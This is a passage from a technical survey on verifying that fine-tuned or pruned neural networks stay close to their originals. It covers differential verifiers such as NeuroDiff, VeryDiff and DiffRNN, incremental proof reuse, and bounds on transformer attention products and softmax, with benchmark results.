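The first experiments, with ReluDiff and NeuroDiff in 2020, used 49 such networks. The researchers truncated each network's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to make the updated model, which changes most weights by less than 0.1 percent. Paulsen and Wang then compared NeuroDiff with an upgraded ReluDiff that used the same bounds for the individual networks, and allowed 30 minutes per proof.

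The ACAS Xu outputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. At ε = 0.05, NeuroDiff proved all 143 cases and ReluDiff proved 141. At ε = 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 and ReluDiff proved 91.

The gap was wider on the large MNIST network, where the goal was ε = 1. In one test, a few randomly chosen pixels could take any value while the rest of the image stayed fixed. With 15 free pixels, both tools succeeded on all 100 images. With 24, NeuroDiff succeeded on 99 and ReluDiff on 1. With 27, NeuroDiff succeeded on 83 and ReluDiff on none. When every pixel could vary slightly, NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 gray levels out of 255, while ReluDiff began to have difficulty at 4.

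Paulsen and Wang also measured what each of NeuroDiff's two ideas contributes. With every pixel free to vary by 8 gray levels, a single pass of ReluDiff proved an average ε of 3.80. Tilted planes alone reduced this to 2.39 and extra variables alone only to 3.77, but together they reduced it to 1.30. The extra variables probably need the planes because otherwise the next unstable neuron replaces the whole expression, including the variable, with a constant range.

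### Pruned networks

Pruning changes a network much more than truncation does. Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on 306 questions about ACAS Xu networks that had lost 5 to 30 percent of their neurons, with ε = 0.05. They also tested it on 701 questions about an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that had lost 5 percent, with ε = 1. The MNIST regions surrounded 100 images and let either every pixel vary by 3 to 6 gray levels or 15 to 24 pixels vary freely. Each tool had two minutes per question on one processor core.

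VeryDiff's main competitor was α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to CROWN and was the fastest tool at the 2024 international verification competition. Marabou was the fastest CPU-only tool there. Both tools verify one network at a time, so Teuber and colleagues merged each pair of networks into a single network that the tools could check. NNEquiv is an earlier equivalence verifier that does not track differences. In the table, "speedup" is VeryDiff's median speedup over the other tool on the questions both settled.

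| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | Counterexamples | Speedup | MNIST: proved | Counterexamples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – | 352 | 62 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 | 175 | 110 | 516.9 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |

VeryDiff settled all but 3 of the ACAS Xu questions. On MNIST it proved twice as many equivalences as α,β-CROWN, but it left 287 questions open and found fewer counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because it starts with an adversarial attack, a fast search for inputs that break the property. VeryDiff doesn't include such an attack.

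Teuber and colleagues warn that the MNIST speedup of 516.9 may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend 80 percent of its time tightening the ranges of individual neurons. The number of questions solved is still accurate. The team also ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor core, whereas it normally uses a graphics processor.

The comparison with NeuroDiff was separate because NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class. VeryDiff proved this easier property in 169 of 338 ACAS Xu cases and NeuroDiff in 121, with VeryDiff achieving a median speedup of 43.1 over NeuroDiff. In 1,089 cases on three MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved it in 457 and NeuroDiff in 410, and the median speedup was 4.5.

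Not all of VeryDiff's lead comes from tracking differences. Teuber and colleagues also ran the tool with the differential zonotope switched off, so that it bounded each network separately and subtracted:

| Networks | Proved with differential zonotope | Proved without |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST, pruned | 352 | 23 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |

On ACAS Xu the differential zonotope added one proof and made the median run slightly slower, so VeryDiff's lead there must come from other parts of the tool. The zonotope probably helped so little because splitting works well with only 5 inputs. Halving each input range a few times leaves regions small enough that even separate bounds on the two networks are tight. This is impossible with MNIST's 784 inputs, so the bound on the difference has to be tight from the start. A transformer is much closer to the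 MNIST case, since GPT-2 small represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers.

The last row is the closest of the three to fine-tuning. Teuber and colleagues removed 21 or 51 percent of these networks' weights, then trained the rest further to recover accuracy. The differential zonotope still helped a lot, but of 3,200 questions, VeryDiff proved equivalence in only 484 and found counterexamples in 310, leaving about three quarters open. These results are all for ε-equivalence. For Top-1 equivalence, the differential zonotope made VeryDiff slightly worse.

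### What reduces the advantage

Teuber and colleagues studied the effect of larger weight changes on small networks that classify rice grains, with 7 inputs and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. The property to be proved was that both networks choose the same class wherever the reference model is confident enough. The differential zonotope helped most when the absolute weight changes summed to less than 100. For sums below 20, median speedups were more than 100-fold and sometimes more than 1,000-fold.

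These thresholds don't carry over to larger networks because the total depends on the number of weights. Changing every weight in GPT-2 small by one millionth would already give a total of about 124.

Retraining also seems to reduce the benefit of the differential zonotope. Among networks that were only pruned, VeryDiff proved 199 questions both with and without it, and another 37 only with it. Among networks that were pruned and then retrained for five epochs (passes over the training data), it proved 339 both ways and only 8 more with the differential zonotope. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the first group included networks with at most 50 percent of their neurons pruned and the second included networks with up to 90 percent pruned. But retraining is likely to have this effect because it changes more of the weights, which tends to enlarge the affine step's (W₁ − W₂)v₂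 term. As this term grows, the difference bound gets closer to the one obtained by subtracting two separate ranges.

The speedups also fell when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. Teuber and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger total weight change in deeper networks. They also conjecture that ReLU approximation errors build up from layer to layer. They suggest that engineers who plan to verify equivalence make networks wider instead of deeper, but this advice is little help with an existing language model, whose depth is already fixed.

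### Recurrent networks

Before transformers, the usual networks for sequences were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one input at a time and carry a hidden state h from each step to the next. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DIFFRNN*, extended differential verification to them. In a simple RNN the new state is

h(t) = σ(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b),

where σ is a smooth function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Let δ(t) be the updated model's state minus the reference model's state, let W′_h be the updated model's weights, and let ΔW_h and ΔW_x be the weight changes. If the biases are the same, the difference before σ is

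W′_h δ(t−1) + ΔW_h h(t−1) + ΔW_x x(t).

This is the affine rule for ordinary layers plus a term for the new input. Each time step acts like another layer with the same weights, so changing one weight adds to the difference at every step.

The sigmoid needs a new rule. Suppose a neuron's input is x in the reference model and x + d in the updated one. The outputs then differ by σ(x + d) − σ(x). For any x, this difference grows with d, so its maximum is at the largest d. If that d is positive, the difference is greatest at x = −d/2, where the two inputs lie on either side of 0, the point at which the sigmoid is steepest. If d is at most 0.1, the outputs differ by at most about 0.025. DiffRNN handles all combinations of ranges with 12 such cases, so it doesn't have to solve an optimization problem for each neuron. But the result is a constant range, with the same drawback as in ReluDiff.

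Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested DiffRNN on 12 feed-forward networks with sigmoid or tanh functions, 12 simple RNNs and 6 LSTMs. An LSTM is a more complex RNN that also multiplies varying quantities together. DiffRNN bounds the differences between those products by numerical search followed by a formal check. As before, the task was MNIST or HAR, and the weights were changed from 32-bit to 16-bit. In one kind of input region, every input could vary by up to 1 percent of its range in either direction.

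On average, DiffRNN's bounds were 2.73 times tighter than those of POPQORN, a verifier for single RNNs, and took about 60 percent less time to compute. With two identical networks, POPQORN could not prove any ε below 2, while DiffRNN could prove any positive ε. So the method works on sequences and smooth functions, but the average gain is modest for such a small weight change.

### One network with two inputs

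Differential zonotopes can also compare two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. Athavale and colleagues do this in TwoSafe, a June 2026 tool that builds on VeryDiff. Both runs use the same weights, so the affine step adds no new difference, but the difference no longer starts at 0 because the inputs differ.

The two inputs share most of their range, and each also has a small generator of its own. If both lie in [0, 1] and may differ by at most 0.1, TwoSafe writes them as

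x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

Their difference is 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The same situation arises inside a fine-tuned model after the last layer that fine-tuning changed: the original and fine-tuned weights are identical from there on, but the values entering the layers already differ. TwoSafe's results therefore also give some idea of how well zonotopes track an existing difference through a network.

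TwoSafe tries to prove that whenever the network is confident enough about any input in a large region, it assigns the same class to every nearby input. The previous verifier for this property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Within a two-hour limit, TwoSafe produced proofs for a HAR network with 500 ReLUs and for an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 ReLUs.

The ACAS Xu network was far harder to verify than the HAR network, although it had fewer neurons and only 5 inputs. For HAR, with inputs that could differ by 0.001, TwoSafe needed less than 3 seconds and no splitting at any confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.99. For ACAS Xu, the proof took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and TwoSafe timed out at 0.6. The ACAS Xu network was deeper, but depth may not be the only reason for the difference, since the HAR network's training included a penalty on large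 weights, which tends to make verification easier.

TwoSafe also proved less on HAR when the inputs could differ by 0.01 instead of 0.001, succeeding only at the 0.99 threshold. For ACAS Xu, Athavale and colleagues found no input in the region for which the network reached the required confidence. If none exists, the property is true only because it never applies, and proving it gives no information about the network's behavior.

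### Reusing the old proof

Developers often need the updated model to keep a property they have already proved for the reference model, such as robustness around certain images, but don't need the two models to match. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the earlier proof to verify the property on the updated model, without bounding the difference between the networks.

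A branch-and-bound proof splits the problem into cases, for example by the sign of a ReLU's input. These splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases that the verifier could prove directly. An updated model with the same architecture has the same ReLUs, so the same splits apply to it. IVAN therefore starts from the old leaves and splits further only those that the verifier can't prove directly for the updated model.

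IVAN also improves the tree before reusing it. It scores each split by how much that split tightened the bound in the old proof, counting only the case that improved less. It then removes splits with low scores and favors high-scoring ones if it needs to split again. In a small example from the paper, a proof from scratch bounds 9 cases. Reusing the leaves reduces this to 5, and removing a poor split reduces it to 3.

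Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons after rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. For image classifiers, the overall speedup was 1.87 to 4.43 times with 16 bits and 1.25 to 2.02 times with 8 bits. For ACAS Xu, it was 9.5 times with 16 bits and 3.1 times with 8 bits. The best single case was 43 times faster because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28.

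To see when reuse stops helping, they also changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 percent. The table gives the average speedup over a proof from scratch, so a value below 1 means IVAN was slower. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image.

| Network | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
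| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 5 percent, IVAN loses most of its benefit on every network except the smallest, and at 10 percent it is usually slower than verifying from scratch. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 percent test changes a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually does, though they did not test a fine-tuned network. Their speedups for 8-bit quantization are similar to those at 2 percent.

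They also prove how large a change the old tree can tolerate if only the last layer changes. Let the property be c · y ≥ 0 for the output y, and let E be the change in the last layer's weights. The old tree still proves the property if

‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖c‖ · η),

where m is the smallest margin by which the old proof succeeded and η is the largest norm that the verifier allows for the values entering the last layer. The reason is that E can lower c · y by at most ‖c‖ · ‖E‖ · η. As in differential verification, loose ranges for the values leave less room for a weight change.

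IVAN can handle a fine-tune that deliberately changes the outputs, as long as the property still holds, whereas an ε-equivalence proof must fail if the outputs change by more than ε. But IVAN needs a finished branch-and-bound proof for the reference model, so it can't help when that model is too large to verify.

### Tool support and the lack of a verifier for attention

Software for differential verification is still limited. NeuroDiff handles only feed-forward ReLU networks. Teuber and colleagues found that the public code of another tool, VeriPrune, is equivalent to ReluDiff's, so VeriPrune adds little in practice. They suggest adding difference bounds to general verifiers such as Marabou.

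KASTEL's *Differential Verification for Computational Graphs* is an undated bachelor's thesis proposal from Karlsruhe, where VeryDiff also originated. It proposes writing the weight differences as a computational graph (a network laid out as a series of basic operations) and passing it to auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for such graphs. The affine rule needs only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, so the one new component would be a bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(y). The proposal contains no results.

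No published differential verifier appears to handle attention. In their related work, Athavale and colleagues discuss ReluDiff, NeuroDiff, VeryDiff and QEBVerif (a tool for quantized networks), but no differential verifier for transformers. Even with a graph-based tool, someone would first have to derive difference bounds for the operations that ReLU networks lack, starting with the product of a query and a key.

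## Attention: bounding the difference of two products

In a ReLU network, every multiplication has a fixed weight as one factor, so the affine step can carry a difference through a layer exactly. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and in both products both factors depend on the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this *cross-nonlinearity* in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, and it was one of the obstacles they overcame to build the first verifier for transformers. Softmax comes between the two products and needs its own bounds, so we assume for now that the verifier already has ranges for the attention weights.

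### A difference rule for products

Let q be one entry of a query and k the matching entry of a key, with subscript 1 for the reference model and 2 for the updated model. Write δq = q₂ − q₁ and δk = k₂ − k₁, which is the opposite order of subtraction from the ReLU formulas. Subtracting and adding q₁k₂ gives

q₂k₂ − q₁k₁ = (q₂k₂ − q₁k₂) + (q₁k₂ − q₁k₁),

and so

**q₂k₂ − q₁k₁ = δq·k₂ + q₁·δk.**

No published transformer verifier appears to use this rule, but the algebra is the same as in the affine step, where one of the two factors is a weight matrix. The rule is exact, and it gives 0 if neither factor has changed.

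Suppose q₁ and k both lie in [1, 2], and fine-tuning raises q by some δq in [0, 0.01] and does not change k. Bounding the two products separately puts q₁k in [1, 4] and q₂k in [1, 4.02], so subtracting the intervals gives [−3, 3.02]. Under the rule, only δq·k remains, so the difference lies in [0, 0.02]. This is the exact range, and it is about 300 times narrower than [−3, 3.02].

If fine-tuning also raises k by up to 0.01, the rule gives [0, 0.0201] + [0, 0.02] = [0, 0.0401]. This range is exact too, since 2.01 × 2.01 − 2 × 2 = 0.0401. In general, the difference equals δq·k₁ + q₁·δk + δq·δk, which is linear in each variable when the other three are fixed, so its extremes occur where every variable is at an end point of its range. A verifier that has only separate ranges for q₁, k₁, δq and δk can therefore find the best possible range for the difference by trying all 16 combinations of end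 points.

An attention score in GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8. If each query entry can move by 0.01 in either direction and each key entry lies in [−2, 2], each product changes by at most 0.02 and the score by at most 64 × 0.02 / 8 = 0.16. But the score can change by that much only if all 64 coordinates reach their worst case on the same input.

In the first block that fine-tuning changes, a verifier can avoid some of this loss, because both models still receive the same token vectors. There the score is zᵢᵀMzⱼ with M = W_QᵀW_K/√d_k, and the difference between the two scores is

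s₂ − s₁ = zᵢᵀ(M₂ − M₁)zⱼ.

The matrix M₂ − M₁ sums over the 64 coordinates, so changes with opposite signs cancel before the verifier computes any bounds. In later blocks, the tokens also differ between the two models, so the term above uses the updated model's tokens and two more terms appear: δzᵢᵀM₁zⱼ, with zⱼ from the updated model, and zᵢᵀM₁δzⱼ, with zᵢ from the reference model.

The rule still multiplies two varying quantities, because k₂ and q₁ depend on the input, and usually δq and δk do too. Suppose a token attends to itself with k = x and δq = 0.01x, for x in [−1, 1]. The difference is 0.01x², which lies in [0, 0.01]. Multiplying the two ranges gives [−0.01, 0.01], because interval arithmetic allows δq and k to have opposite signs. The error is now small, since δq is small, but bounding a transformer introduces many such errors, and later blocks can amplify them.

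### Attention weights times values

The same rule covers the second product. For one token, with attention weight a and one entry v of its value vector, a₂v₂ − a₁v₁ = δa·v₂ + a₁·δv. Summing over the tokens j gives the change in the head's weighted average:

Σⱼ δaⱼ·v₂ⱼ + Σⱼ a₁ⱼ·δvⱼ.

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, which helps bound both sums. The sum with δv is a weighted average of the value changes, so it can't exceed the largest of them in magnitude. If there are 20 tokens whose values each change by at most 0.01, a verifier that only restricts each weight to [0, 1] adds 20 separate intervals and gets [−0.2, 0.2]. Also requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives [−0.01, 0.01] for any number of tokens.

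In the other sum, the changes δaⱼ add up to 0, because both sets of weights add up to 1. A verifier can therefore subtract the same constant from every value without changing the result, so only the spread of the values matters. For example, if the values lie in [5, 6] and the absolute weight changes total at most 0.1, multiplying by the largest value gives a bound of 0.6. Subtracting 5.5 from every value first puts them between −0.5 and 0.5, which reduces the bound to 0.05.

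### How DiffRNN bounds products in an LSTM

The closest published precedent is DiffRNN. An LSTM multiplies a gate σ(x), which lies between 0 and 1, by a stored value y. Mohammadinejad and colleagues let the gate's input change by dx and the value by dy, and rewrite the difference as

σ(x + dx)(y + dy) − σ(x)y = (σ(x + dx) − σ(x))·y + σ(x + dx)·dy.

This is the product rule with the updated gate in one term and the reference value in the other. Because the gate is always positive, the expression increases with dy, so its maximum is at the upper end of dy's range. DiffRNN searches over the remaining three variables with differential evolution, a numerical method that repeatedly improves a set of candidate solutions. This search can miss the true maximum, so DiffRNN checks the result with dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, and widens the bound slightly until dReal confirms it.

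An LSTM's new cell state is the sum of two such products, and its difference depends on eight variables. DiffRNN bounds the two products independently and adds the bounds, which makes the search feasible but ignores any dependence between the products.

Attention weights are positive too, so DiffRNN's argument about dy also works for a weight times a value, but not for scores, because query entries can have either sign. Numerical search would take too long, because GPT-2 small on 20 tokens has about 1.9 million products for the scores alone (144 heads × 210 token pairs per head × 64 products per pair). These products contain no sigmoid, so trying the 16 corners gives the exact range without a search.

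### Planes and zonotopes for a single product

Plain ranges lose the connection to the input, so single-network verifiers bound a product by linear expressions. For x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], Shi and colleagues enclose xy between two planes:

lower: l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
upper: u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The product exceeds the lower plane by (x − l_x)(y − l_y), and the upper plane exceeds the product by (x − l_x)(u_y − y). Neither difference is ever negative. The verifier uses these planes to bound queries times keys and attention weights times values. It also uses them for the division in softmax, by bounding 1/y and then multiplying.

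Shi and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to three layers by moving the vector of one word and measuring the largest radius at which they could prove that the prediction stays the same. They compared it with the distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction. With distances measured in the Euclidean norm, the proved radius averaged the following shares of that distance on two sets of reviews, Yelp and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank):

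| Layers | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 29% |

The true safe radius can be smaller than the distance to the nearest such word, so these percentages may understate how tight the bounds are. The bounds still loosen quickly with depth. On the three-layer Yelp model, interval bound propagation gave an average radius of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.072 with planes. Shi and colleagues left out BERT and other large pretrained models because they considered them too hard to verify tightly.

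At the center of the box, the upper plane exceeds the product by a quarter of the width of x times the width of y. Ataei proves that no other upper plane can be closer to the product there. Any plane that lies above the product at two opposite corners must be at least as high at the center as the average of the product's values at those corners.

The planes also apply unchanged to the difference rule, where their error shrinks along with the weight change. This is a derivation, not a published result. If q and k each have a range of width 1, the error at the center is 0.25. In the term δq·k, where δq has a range of width 0.01, the error is 0.0025. Bounding the two models separately leaves an error of about 0.25 in each, however similar they are.

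Zonotopes work in a similar way. In the scalar example, write k = 1.5 + 0.5e₂ and δq = 0.005 + 0.005e₃, where e₂ and e₃ lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying gives

δq·k = 0.0075 + 0.0025e₂ + 0.0075e₃ + 0.0025e₂e₃.

A zonotope can't contain the product e₂e₃, so a simple rule replaces it with a new generator, which also ranges over [−1, 1]. Hand calculation gives these ranges for q₂k − q₁k:

| Method | Range |
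|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 0.02] |
| Separate intervals | [−3, 3.02] |
| Separate planes | [−1, 1.02] |
| Separate zonotopes | [−0.505, 0.52] |
| Difference rule with intervals | [0, 0.02] |
| Difference rule with planes | [0, 0.02] |
| Difference rule with zonotopes | [−0.005, 0.02] |

The rule matters far more than the choice between intervals, planes and zonotopes. With zonotopes, the rule gives a slightly negative lower bound, which a verifier can correct by also running intervals.

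*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepT, a zonotope verifier for single transformers. DeepT extends zonotopes so that some generators can share a Euclidean or sum-of-absolute-values limit instead of each ranging freely between −1 and 1, and it adds rules for dot products and softmax. It certified radii on average 28 times larger than the best earlier method did. It also proved that long sentences keep their classification even if every word can be swapped for a synonym. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

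A differential version of DeepT would need the two models to share generators, as in VeryDiff. Each of the millions of products adds new generators, so it would also have to merge generators as it went. DeepT already reduces their number this way for a single model.

### Fusing two planes with a ReLU

Shi and colleagues' planes touch the surface z = xy along two edges of the box. A second pair touches it along the opposite edges:

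lower: u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
upper: l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y.

Neither pair is tighter everywhere. At each point the smaller of the two upper planes is the better bound, but taking the smaller one produces a bent surface, and tracking every combination of pieces would take exponentially long. BuFFeT, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2026, gets around this with a ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, their minimum is

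U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing the ReLU with CROWN's lower line, which has slope α, gives the single plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. This plane is U₁, the one Shi and colleagues use, when α = 0, and U₂ when α = 1. The lower planes combine in the same way.

BuFFeT has two ways to choose α. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, sets it to 0 or 1 by comparing how far U₁ − U₂ can go above and below zero. The optimizing version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps until the proved gap between the correct class and the others becomes positive or the step limit is reached. The formulas imply that U₁ − U₂ can go exactly as far above zero as below when the verifier has only separate ranges for q and k. The r-BuFFeT rule therefore gives no basis for choosing between the planes without some information about how q and k vary together.

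Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten sentiment classifiers. These were models with 1, 2, 3 and 6 layers and the four-layer TinyBERT, with one version of each trained on SST and another on Yelp. Each task was again to find the largest safe radius around one word. All the methods certified similar radii on the one-layer models. On the six-layer models, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as Shi and colleagues' verifier did, and o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times.

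The larger gains took much longer to compute. On the six-layer SST model, the average search for a radius took 11 seconds with the original planes, 13 seconds with r-BuFFeT and 974 seconds with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT trained on SST, the averages were 4, 5 and 281 seconds, respectively.

These gains are also the best cases, and a separate test found a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues fixed the radius for a three-layer SST model and measured how much the proved gap between the classes grew. It grew by 0.46 percent with o-BuFFeT, by 1.18 percent with a tighter softmax bound, and by 1.61 percent with both. In that test, better planes for the products helped less than a better softmax bound. The models with 1 to 6 layers also use a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the variance, which makes them easier to verify than a standard transformer.

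BuFFeT's mixture of planes should work on δq·k₂ and q₁·δk as it does on q·k, since each is a product of two bounded quantities. But it has less room to improve the bounds, because the two planes are close together when one factor has a narrow range.

An exact method for small transformers also has to deal with the products. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) replace softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function whose weights also add up to 1, and write the whole network as an optimization problem with integer variables. Sparsemax removes the exponentials, but the products of variables remain as quadratic constraints, so the solver has to handle a harder kind of problem than it would for a ReLU network. They applied the method to models that warn drivers when a car is leaving its lane. Two shortcuts that tighten the variables' ranges made it about ten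 times faster, but they describe the method as only an interim solution.

### The complexity of one attention head

Even an ideal bound on each product would not show how hard the whole head is to verify. Ataei studies the largest value one head's output can reach in a chosen direction as its input tokens vary, and finds that the difficulty depends mainly on whether the query varies.

If the query and one other token each vary in a box, finding the maximum is NP-hard, even though the head attends to only two tokens. In the proof, the query token contains a vector u and the other token a vector u′, with every entry in [−1, 1]. The weights make the other token's score equal to uᵀQu′/T, where Q is a matrix built from a graph and T is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The query token's score for itself is 0, the other token's value is 1 and the query's own value is 0. The output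 is then

1 / (1 + exp(−uᵀQu′/T)),

which increases with uᵀQu′. The maximum of uᵀQu′ is four times the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices when every vertex belongs to one of them. Finding the maximum cut is a standard NP-hard problem. The values don't vary at all in this construction, so the difficulty comes from the product of query and key.

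Even approximating the maximum can be hard. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score between the two tokens can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the maximum to within 1/200 of the output's range when the inputs lie in boxes. If the values are fixed and the two tokens lie in balls centered at zero, the maximum is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open the case of balls with more tokens or varying values.

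A fixed query makes the problem tractable. Each token then affects only its own score sⱼ and its own value hⱼ, and the output is Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). It exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on only one token, so an algorithm can maximize the terms separately and then adjust λ until the largest possible sum is 0. That λ is the exact maximum. On GPT-2 small, the computation takes a median of 0.13 seconds per head.

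The same method solves the problem when each token has a list of possible replacements, such as synonyms. The algorithm runs once for each replacement of the query token, with the query fixed during each run. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with the number of tokens, but the algorithm does not go through them all.

### Bounds on GPT-2 small

Ataei gives a certificate for a varying query over continuous regions. It treats the products of attention weights and tokens as new variables and constrains them jointly. This preserves the dependence between the weights and the tokens, which is lost if each operation is bounded separately. When the region is small, halving its radius divides the certificate's error by about four.

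Ataei compared this certificate with CROWN and with α-CROWN, which searches for better slopes, on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The test used five prompts, with the fifth token as the query, so each head attended to five tokens. Each normalized token could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the token's length. The error in the table is the bound minus the true maximum, as a percentage of the full range over which the head's output can move. When the query varies, no exact maximum is available, so the reference value comes from a numerical search. All figures are medians.

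| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

At a radius of 1 percent, letting the query vary raises CROWN's error from 11 to 217 percent. Part of the increase occurs because the attention weights can change more when the query also varies. But on the same inputs, the error of Ataei's certificate rises only from 2.2 to 9.8 percent. Interval bound propagation is useless at every radius, with errors of at least 570 percent.

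Tighter bounds also take longer to compute here. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, while the certificate took a median of 22 seconds when the query varied. With 13 tokens instead of 5, it took 382 seconds per head, or about 15 hours for all 144 heads run one after another. These bounds cover only single heads, with the perturbation applied directly to each head's input tokens. A bound for the whole model would also have to combine heads and blocks, and bounding their operations separately would loosen it further.

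The wide ranges in these tests are a concern for differential verification too, because the difference rule multiplies small changes by ranges like these, as the affine step does in a ReLU network. At a radius of about 0.4 percent, the certified range of at least one attention weight in a typical head already spans a factor of e (about 2.7).

### Whether the difference of two heads is just as hard

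Ataei's results concern a single attention head, whereas a differential verifier only has to bound the difference between two similar heads. The following argument is a derivation, not a published result.

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the value matrix W_V, and both heads receive the same tokens. Their queries and keys are then identical, so their attention weights are too. The outputs differ by

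Σⱼ aⱼ·W_O·ΔW_V·zⱼ.

This is the output of an ordinary attention head whose value matrix is ΔW_V, so bounding the difference between the two heads is the same as bounding a single head. Ataei's results apply directly.

A rank-1 LoRA update to W_V is enough to make the difference NP-hard to maximize over boxes, because the value matrix in the hard example above only has to pick out one coordinate of each token and so has rank 1. This is true even if the reference head's value matrix is zero, so the head always outputs zero and is trivial to verify. Conversely, two identical heads always differ by 0, however hard each one is to verify alone. The difficulty of verifying the reference head therefore doesn't determine the difficulty of verifying the change.

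As with ReLU networks, a smaller update doesn't make the worst case easier, and bounding the maximum to within 1/200 of the difference's range stays as hard as before. But a verifier rarely needs that much precision. Since the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, the difference lies between the smallest and largest of the value changes W_O·ΔW_V·zⱼ. These are linear in the tokens and easy to bound, and they shrink in proportion to the update. If ε is larger than all of them, this head's contribution is within ε, so the hardness result matters only for smaller ε.

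Changes to the query or key matrix behave similarly at the level of scores. In the first changed block, the difference zᵢᵀ(M₂ − M₁)zⱼ is again a product of two varying tokens. If M₂ − M₁ contains the matrix Q from Ataei's proof, finding the largest score change over boxes is NP-hard. But for boxes centered at zero, a standard semidefinite relaxation (a convex problem solvable in polynomial time) gives a bound at most 1.783 times the true maximum. Applied to M₂ − M₁, the relaxation overestimates the largest score change by at most that factor, so its error also shrinks with the update.

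The exact algorithm for a fixed query still works when fine-tuning changes only the value or output matrix. If the attention scores change too, the difference is between two ratios with different denominators. Putting them over a common denominator produces products of terms from different tokens, so the algorithm can no longer maximize one token at a time. This case would need a new method, though this doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

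Fixed queries are also rare beyond the first block. If an input region varies only the earlier words of a prompt, the last token's initial vector is fixed, and so is its query in the first block. That block adds information from the varying words to the last token's vector, so the token's query varies in every later block. Lists of synonyms have the same problem because, after one block, each token's vector depends on the choices made for all the tokens it attends to, so the number of possible vectors multiplies with every word that can change.

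## Softmax: bounding the difference of two attention patterns

The rules for products assumed the ranges of the attention weights were known. Softmax computes these weights from a token's scores, and the weights form the token's *attention pattern*. A differential verifier has to bound how much this pattern can change when fine-tuning changes the scores. Verifiers for single transformers already bound softmax, and their methods have improved considerably since 2020.

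### From three steps to one function

Shi and colleagues split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. Their verifier encloses each exponential between two straight lines, adds up the lines, and treats the division as a reciprocal followed by a product. Each step adds its own error. Bonaert and colleagues avoided the product by dividing through first, which gives

aⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sₗ − sⱼ)), with the sum over all other tokens l.

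BuFFeT, the 2026 verifier from Liu and colleagues, still splits softmax the way Shi and colleagues did.

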